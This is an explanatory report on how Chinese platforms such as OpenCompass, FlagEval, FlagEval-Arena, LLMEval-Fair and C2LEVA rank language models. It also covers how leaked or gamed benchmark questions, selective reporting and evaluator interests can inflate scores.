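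The cascade evaluator checks answers with rules first and sends only the ones the rules reject to a judge. If a model answers 100 questions and the rules accept 70 answers, the judge checks the other 30. If it accepts 12 of them, the final score is 82%, with 30 judge calls instead of 100. The judge can only raise the score, because it doesn't check the answers the rules accepted. If two of its 12 acceptances are mistakes, the score is two points too high, and no later step corrects it.

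There is also a parallel mode, in which the rules and the judge both mark every answer and approval from either is enough. This mode gives the same final score as the cascade if the judge's decisions are the same, although *OpenCompass* describes it as more tolerant. The additional calls provide the judge's verdicts on answers that the rules accepted, which can expose faulty rules.

### CompassBench and CompassRank

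Anyone can use the OpenCompass software. Shanghai AI Laboratory also writes its own questions, called CompassBench, and publishes rankings on a site called CompassRank. *CompassBench 介绍*, OpenCompass's introduction to the 2024 version, lists seven abilities: language, reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code, following instructions and acting as an agent. The laboratory publishes the marking rules and sample questions, but says the real mathematics and agent tests use similar questions, not the published ones.

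For questions with fixed answers, CompassBench prompts models to reason step by step without solved examples. An answer counts as wrong if the software cannot extract it because the model did not follow the required format. For open questions, a model judge compares the reply with a reference reply and chooses one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse. The judge gets a checklist for the question, has to write its analysis before deciding, and is told to declare ties sparingly. SuperCLUE's 2023 test counted a tie with ChatGPT the same as a win, so a model that tied every time would have scored 100%.

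In its January 2026 ranking of 26 models, OpenCompass (司南, or Sinan, in Chinese) put Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Preview first (*Gemini-3-Pro-Preview登顶,大模型迈入Agent元年丨大语言模型1月最新榜单揭晓*, 2026). The top ten also included DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5 and a January version of Qwen3-Max.

The academic leaderboard on the same site uses public tests instead of CompassBench. *OpenCompass* prints a snapshot from early 2026, in which Gemini-3-Pro-Preview led with an average of 81.32, followed by Zhipu's GLM-5 with 78.98 and GPT-5 with 78.84. GLM-5 beat Gemini on three of the six tests, which covered instruction following, competition mathematics and programming. About 70% of Gemini's lead over GLM-5 came from one very difficult test, Humanity's Last Exam, on which Gemini scored 38% and GLM-5 scored 28%. All six tests are in English, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well the models handle Chinese.

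### FlagEval's automatic tests

BAAI's FlagEval also combines software, its own test data and public rankings. Its team built *FlagEvalMM* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) for models that handle images or video. It has two separate programs. An evaluation server holds the questions and marks the answers, while a model runner fetches the questions, gets the model's replies and sends them to the server, so users can change the model's set-up without changing the marking software.

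To compare models that answer questions about images, FlagEval ranks them on each ability and averages the ranks. Google's Gemini-2.0-pro came first with an average rank of 2.1, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B with 4.6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 4.2 in English but 13.5 in Chinese, and 6.9 overall. The published averages fit a weighting of five parts English to two parts Chinese, which is why Claude's overall average is closer to its English one. With equal weights, Claude would average 8.9 and fall well behind InternVL2.5-78B, with which it tied at 6.9.

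Three human raters also score each picture from image generators on how well it matches the prompt, how realistic and attractive it is, and whether it is safe. Automatic scores agreed only partly with the human scores, with correlations of 0.76 for matching the prompt and 0.59 for attractiveness. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 had the highest automatic scores on both, but the human raters' weighted total placed it third, behind image models from Tencent and ByteDance.

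### FlagEval-Arena

BAAI opened FlagEval-Arena in late September 2024 and promoted it on WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to reach people outside the technology community. By 2025 it had collected tens of thousands of valid votes. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of about 2,000 labelled text prompts, 68% were requests for information, 13% were writing tasks, 8% were programming tasks, and less than 2% were standard mathematics problems.

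The platform shows a user two anonymous replies and then, after the user votes, the models' names. It excludes conversations in which a model reveals its identity. The user has six voting options: either reply is better, either is much better, the two tie, or both are bad. LM Arena offered only four, without the two for "much better".

To turn votes into a ranking, Zheng and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength $\beta$ and predicts the chance that A beats B:

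$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}}$$

A statistical fit finds the model strengths that best match all the votes, so a win over a strong opponent raises a model's score more than a win over a weak one. A vote that A is "much better" counts as a full win for A, "better" counts as 0.75 of a win, and a tie counts as half.

These finer weights made no notable difference to the final ranking. Users chose one of the two tie options in 15% of FlagEval-Arena votes, compared with 36% in a sample from LM Arena. Zheng and colleagues think the new voting buttons are the most likely cause of this difference, but the two sites also had different users, prompts and models. A fair test would randomly give visitors to a single site either four or six buttons.

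The leading text models in March 2025 were:

| Model | Score | Votes | Rank | Rank adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 1149 | 3,207 | 1 | 3 |
| Doubao-pro-32k | 1135 | 3,092 | 1 | 2 |
| Nanbeige2-Turbo | 1132 | 3,494 | 1 | 3 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 1125 | 2,103 | 1 | 1 |
| Yi-Lightning | 1113 | 2,306 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1095 | 4,344 | 2 | 2 |
| Hunyuan-Turbo | 1091 | 2,091 | 3 | 1 |

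Most scores have a margin of error of 10 to 14 points, so several models share a rank. Gemini-1.5-pro, in tenth place, was 104 points behind o1-mini. If the scores use the 400-point scale common to arenas, o1-mini would be expected to win about 64% of comparisons between the two.

Six of the top seven models are Chinese, partly because the platform mainly included models from Chinese companies. Claude 3.5, one of the strongest models in English, did not reach the top group. It also missed the top group in LM Arena's Chinese-language category, so the language of the prompts probably explains more of the difference than the platform does.

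Formatting was more strongly associated with votes than on LM Arena. Zheng and colleagues estimated the effect of headings at 0.156, compared with 0.043 on LM Arena, and the effect of bold text at 0.170, compared with roughly zero. Adjusting for length and formatting moved o1-mini from first to third and Hunyuan-Turbo from third to first. The adjusted ranking is not necessarily fairer, because models that format their answers well may also write more thorough ones, in which case the adjustment removes some of their real advantage.

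Zheng and colleagues also found that visitors strongly preferred quick answers to those from slower "thinking" models, although o1-mini, a reasoning model, had the highest score. They added a separate mode for people willing to wait. Another new mode lets users rate several models' replies to one prompt on a five-point scale. Rating five models produces ten pairwise comparisons, but they carry less information than ten separate votes because they all come from one person and one prompt.

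### What the platforms test on safety

Safety is a small part of the general rankings. It was one of SuperCLUE's ten categories in 2023, with 30 multiple-choice items. In September 2023 SuperCLUE also released a separate safety benchmark, which ChinAI divides into traditional safety, responsible AI and instruction attacks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules). The five tasks in the November 2026 ranking include avoiding made-up facts, but not refusing harmful requests.

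OpenCompass supports safety datasets, but safety is not among the seven abilities CompassBench covered in 2024 or the six tests on the academic leaderboard. FlagEval's human raters score the safety of generated images, but most of the leading image models scored above 95 out of 100, so this test barely distinguishes them. In May 2026, BAAI and several universities and institutes launched a safety platform, FlagSafe. Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026) describes it as a collection of research projects on attacking models to find weaknesses, defending them, and studying how they work internally.

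## Leaked questions, gaming and conflicts of interest

A benchmark score can overstate a model's ability if test questions enter the training data by accident. Developers may also game the benchmark, raising a model's rank without a matching gain in ability, by deliberately training on test questions or by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Scores may also be inflated if the organisation that runs the ranking gains from a particular outcome.

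| Problem | Evidence that would establish it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental leakage | Test questions in the training data, with records of how they got there | A high score |
| Deliberate training on test questions | Messages, code or testimony showing that the developer knew | Signs that the model has memorised questions |
| Selective reporting or repeated submission | A log of every version tested, compared with the published results | Rules that allow many submissions |
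| Bias from an evaluator's interest | Different results from an independent evaluator using the same questions and settings | The interest alone |

### Documented leaks

The clearest Chinese case involves BAAI, which both builds models and runs FlagEval. In a notice on its page for *AquilaChat2 34B*, a 2023 chat model, BAAI disclosed that the training data contained all 1,319 test questions from GSM8K, an English set of school mathematics problems. The questions came from a mathematics dataset of more than two million samples that a regular partner had recommended. The dataset had been checked for duplicates and quality but not for GSM8K test questions, which BAAI called an oversight. BAAI removed its GSM8K results.

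BAAI also wrote that it had searched all two trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of its training data for other tests, including C-Eval, CMMLU and five of CLUE's tasks, but the notice does not include the result. A Hugging Face user, bpHigh, later reported the GSM8K case to a public database of leaks, in *Add Aquila model series which have gsm8k test set contamination*. The database's organisers accepted the report, which relies entirely on BAAI's notice.

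Outsiders can rarely make such a search because developers of open models disclose little about their training data, as *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore look for signs of memorisation in what a model writes. One method is to cut a question off at several points and check whether the model continues it correctly. In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024), Aquila2-34B got at least four of five continuations right for 55% of sampled training questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and for 12% of its test questions. Training on the training questions is legitimate. The model did not reach four out of five on any of GSM8K's test questions, although BAAI had admitted leaking them. Unless the researchers used a later version of the model without the leaked data, their method missed a known leak.

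Other leaks are easier to see. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) prints output in which ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a Baidu model, answers a GSM8K test question and then writes out the next test questions in order, with worked solutions, though its prompt contained none of them. The matching order suggests that the training data included a copy of the test file, whereas a single familiar question could have come from a web page that quoted it. The output does not show whether the developer knew the file was there.

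*Skywork* (2023), the Chinese company Kunlun's report on its Skywork-13B model, proposed a statistical check for leaked test questions. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes the check as comparing how well a model predicts the text of test questions with how well it predicts similar questions it has never seen. Much better prediction of the test questions suggests a leak, but the comparison is fair only if the new questions are as predictable as the test questions. Kunlun also had a competing model to promote, so others have good reason to repeat its comparison, though not to dismiss it.

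### The option-shuffling test

Ni and colleagues designed a check for leaked questions that doesn't require new ones. Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question doesn't change its meaning, so a model that wasn't trained on the question should assign similar probabilities to each order. A model that was trained on it may assign a higher probability to the order in its training data.

One C-Eval question quotes a poem by Lu You that mentions a "grass market" and asks what explains the emergence of such markets. The options are changes in city layout, places of entertainment, the commodity economy and the rise of a civic class. Keeping the letters A to D in place and moving the four texts gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 versions. For each version $i$, with tokens $w_1, w_2, \dots$, the researcher adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens:

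$$\log p_i=\sum_t \log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The simple test flags a question as leaked if the original order has the highest total, so the model doesn't have to answer the question. Qwen2-7B, an Alibaba model, gave the original order of the Lu You question the highest total, while Meta's LLaMA2-7B did not. One such result proves little, because it would happen by chance for 1 in 24 unseen questions. If the test flags 200 questions out of 1,000, when chance would produce about 42, the result is much harder to attribute to chance.

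The simple test fails if someone shuffled the options before the model was trained on them, so Ni and colleagues added an outlier test. It finds the most likely order and flags the question if that order's total is far enough from the other 23. They measured the distance with an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the values at random and scores how quickly each one is separated from the rest.

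To see how well both tests work, Ni and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on half of a set of 1,000 CMMLU questions, then tried to identify that half. The table shows the percentage of questions each test flagged. The figures for unseen questions are calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates.

| Passes over the leaked questions | Simple test: leaked | Simple test: unseen | Outlier test: leaked | Outlier test: unseen |
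|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.2 | 5.6 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 82.4 | 4.8 | 53.6 | 18.6 |
| 5 | 97.8 | 4.6 | 85.6 | 22.2 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 5.2 | 91.8 | 22.2 |

When a model had trained on the leaked questions only once, the simple test missed almost three quarters of them and the outlier test was no better than guessing. A low result therefore does not show that a model never trained on the questions.

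The 4.2% baseline should also be interpreted with caution. In a parallel trial with LLaMA2-7B and the English MMLU, the simple test flagged about 20% of the questions that Ni and colleagues had held back. LLaMA2 may already have seen some of them. Another possible reason is that many options have a natural order, such as rising numbers or "all of the above" at the end, which a model may prefer even if it hasn't seen the question.

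### What the test found in 35 models

Ni and colleagues applied both tests to 35 open models. On CMMLU, the simple test flagged about 4% of questions for nearly every model, as expected by chance. The outlier test flagged more, with the highest figures for Alibaba's Qwen models. Ni and colleagues suggest that CMMLU's makers shuffled the options after collecting the questions, or that model developers shuffled them in the training data. The outlier test's results are weak evidence of a leak, since it also flagged around a fifth of unseen CMMLU questions in the trial.

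The five models with the highest leakage figures on C-Eval were all Qwen models, led by Qwen1.5-110B and Qwen2-72B. GLM4-9B and MiniCPM3-4B had the lowest figures across MMLU, CMMLU and C-Eval. Larger models tended to have higher leakage figures, perhaps because they were trained on more data and memorized it better.

The result for CMB, a Chinese medical benchmark, is much harder to explain away. The simple test flagged 42% of its questions for Qwen2-72B. The chance rate is only 0.8%, because each question has five options, which can be ordered in 120 ways. The Qwen figures were also almost ten times those of other models on the same questions, so a natural order of options cannot explain them.

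The test cannot identify how the questions entered the training data. They could have come from CMB itself or from another website with the same exam questions. Neither would establish intent, and the test does not measure how many points a leak added to a score. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a later study in which Qwen2.5 scored well on established mathematics tests but far worse on newly written ones. This is further evidence of memorisation in the Qwen family, though in a different subject and a later model generation.

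In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models on Discipline Knowledge Acquisition*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used M3KE, a set of 20,477 Chinese exam questions, to examine how much scores depend on familiar wording. On the college questions, Qwen-7B-Chat scored 52.9% with the original text, 49.2% with shuffled options and 39.2% after GPT-4 had reworded the questions. When given only the options, it scored 28.3%, close to guessing, so it had not simply memorised which option was correct. The fall after rewording suggests that it relied on familiar phrasing, although GPT-4 may also have made some questions harder or changed their meaning.

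Liu and colleagues also trained an early ChatGLM model on the whole M3KE benchmark, but it still generally scored below the next two ChatGLM versions. Training on a test therefore does not guarantee a top score, especially for a weak model.

### Repeated submission and selective reporting

C-Eval allows five uploads a day and stores at most ten records per user, but users can delete old records to make room. A developer could therefore test many versions and publish the best, though the rules alone are not evidence that anyone has done so.

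The best-documented dispute concerns Chatbot Arena, now LMArena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and withdraw scores they did not like, and that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's organisers thanked the critics for their feedback and said they planned improvements.

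Choosing the best result from several versions of a model raises its score even if all the versions are equally good. With ten such versions and independent random errors, the best score is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high. If FlagEval-Arena's margins of 10 to 14 points are the usual 95% margins, picking the best of ten would add about 8 to 11 points, enough to reorder second, third and fourth place in its March 2025 table. Publishing the results of every version tested would remove this advantage.

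### Evaluators that build models

Rankings matter commercially because, as Ni and colleagues note, companies and research groups often advertise first places. Some evaluators also build models. BAAI has built the Aquila models, and LLMEval, an evaluation group at Fudan University, credits InternLM-Chat-7B to Shanghai AI Laboratory and SenseTime. Both laboratories therefore have a reason to favour their own models, or the kinds of task those models do well, in their rankings.

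The published results show no clear sign of favoritism. OpenCompass put a Google model first in January 2026, and none of the seven leading text models on FlagEval-Arena in March 2025 came from BAAI. But a good result for a competitor doesn't prove neutrality, because an evaluator can influence a ranking through its choice of tasks, settings and models.

Some safeguards limit that influence. Voters on FlagEval-Arena judge answers without knowing which models wrote them. Outsiders can use the OpenCompass software to repeat its tests on public datasets, though not on CompassBench's hidden questions.

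### LLMEval-Fair

C-Eval hides only its test answers. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) also hides the questions and draws a new sample for each evaluation. The Fudan team collected 78,009 questions from Chinese university exams, about two thirds of them from postgraduate entrance exams, and used a language model to expand them to more than 220,000. In one example, a multiple-choice question about the size of a binary tree became four true-or-false questions, one for each option, so a model that rejected every option would be right three times out of four. Because of this expansion, the bank covers far fewer separate facts than its size suggests.

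LLMEval asks each model 1,000 questions, about 100 in each of ten disciplines. It sends them one at a time without the answers, and gives later models from the same institution different questions. GPT-4o marks each reply from 0 to 3, and the final score is the percentage of available marks. The team tested 59 models over 30 months, up to December 2025. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro came first with 93.67, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 91.23, while GPT-5 scored 87.90.

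Fresh samples make scores less precise, because one model may get easier questions than another. In three samples of 1,000 questions, GPT-4o scored 88.1%, 90.2% and 91.5% of the top model's score. The five models in this trial stayed in the same order, but their average scores were at least 2.6 points apart. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-235B are within one point of each other on the same scale, too close to rank confidently.

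Zhang and colleagues conclude that static benchmarks such as C-Eval are severely contaminated. They removed part of each question and gave models three attempts to restore it. The table shows how many of 1,000 questions each model completed.

| Model | C-Eval | Fudan's private bank |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 224 | 179 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 136 | 80 |
| Doubao-1.5 | 117 | 76 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72 | 36 |
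| GPT-4o | 62 | 48 |
| o3-mini | 45 | 75 |

On average, the models completed 109 C-Eval questions and 82 from the private bank. Five of the six completed more C-Eval questions, which is consistent with some leakage, but the difference is modest and o3-mini completed more from the private bank. Claude also completed 179 questions it had supposedly never seen, which suggests that general knowledge is often enough to fill the gap.

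The rankings add little to this evidence. The rank correlation between C-Eval and LLMEval-Fair was 0.66 across six models, too few for that value to be statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues argue that the two models C-Eval ranked too high, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Doubao-1.5-Pro, also completed the most questions. But DeepSeek-V3 completed more C-Eval questions than Doubao, and C-Eval ranked it two places lower than LLMEval-Fair did.

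The team's figure of 90% agreement between GPT-4o and human experts is actually a Cohen's kappa of about 0.90. Kappa adjusts the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.90 requires 95% actual agreement, so the result is better than "90%" implies. Agreement depends heavily on the judge, though, and Doubao and Gemini averaged kappas of only 0.40 to 0.50 against the same experts.

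Zhang and colleagues also checked whether judges favoured models from their own developer. GPT-4o scored OpenAI models 0.08 marks above the three judges' average. With 3 marks available, that equals 2.7 points on the 100-point scale, more than the gap between first and second place, though the team calls it negligible. GPT-4o may give higher marks in general instead of favouring OpenAI models.

### C2LEVA

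*C2LEVA* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, combines new questions with protection for the data it releases. The benchmark has 22 tasks and 16,115 test items in Chinese and English. Software collects recent text or generates problems from rules. For tasks built from existing text, it then discards items that Llama-3-8B appears to have been trained on, using that model as a proxy for others trained on web data. The filter can miss text that only other models were trained on.

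The team encrypts the released files and adds a watermark, a random sequence of characters, to some questions. If a model later assigns that sequence an unusually high probability, it has probably trained on the file. Encryption makes an accidental leak less likely, but someone could decrypt the file and repost it, and another developer could then collect it by mistake.

Watermarks meant to protect a benchmark can distort its scores. When the team added them to questions that ask models to complete a fact, scores fell by an average of 12% of their original value, and by 16% in Chinese. Claude-3.5's Chinese accuracy dropped from 43.8% to 27.0%. The team therefore marks only a small share of the questions, aiming for a loss of no more than 5%.

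The C2LEVA team reports a correlation of 0.95 between the benchmark's English ranking and Chatbot Arena's as evidence that C2LEVA avoids contamination. That comparison does not test the Chinese half of the benchmark, and it relies on Chatbot Arena being resistant to manipulation, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* disputes.

### The cost of secrecy

Hidden questions are harder to leak, but outsiders cannot check them for wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording or topics that favour one developer. Two annotators reviewed each original LLMEval-Fair question, but while the question bank was private, readers had to trust that review and could not tell whether two models had received equally difficult samples.

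The Fudan team has since made its question bank public. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) describes the bank as private. In the 2026 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues still call it proprietary, but they also announce the release of every question in their section on limitations. LLMEval now lists a public dataset of 229,000 rows on Hugging Face. Outsiders can now check the questions and answers, but developers can also train on them, so the bank no longer protects against inflated scores for new models.

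Like the society contests, a permanent leaderboard could publish each set of questions after use, but it would then need a steady supply of new ones. The Fudan team paid experts $48,700 to annotate and clean its data, or about 62 cents for each original question, excluding the cost of running and marking the tests.
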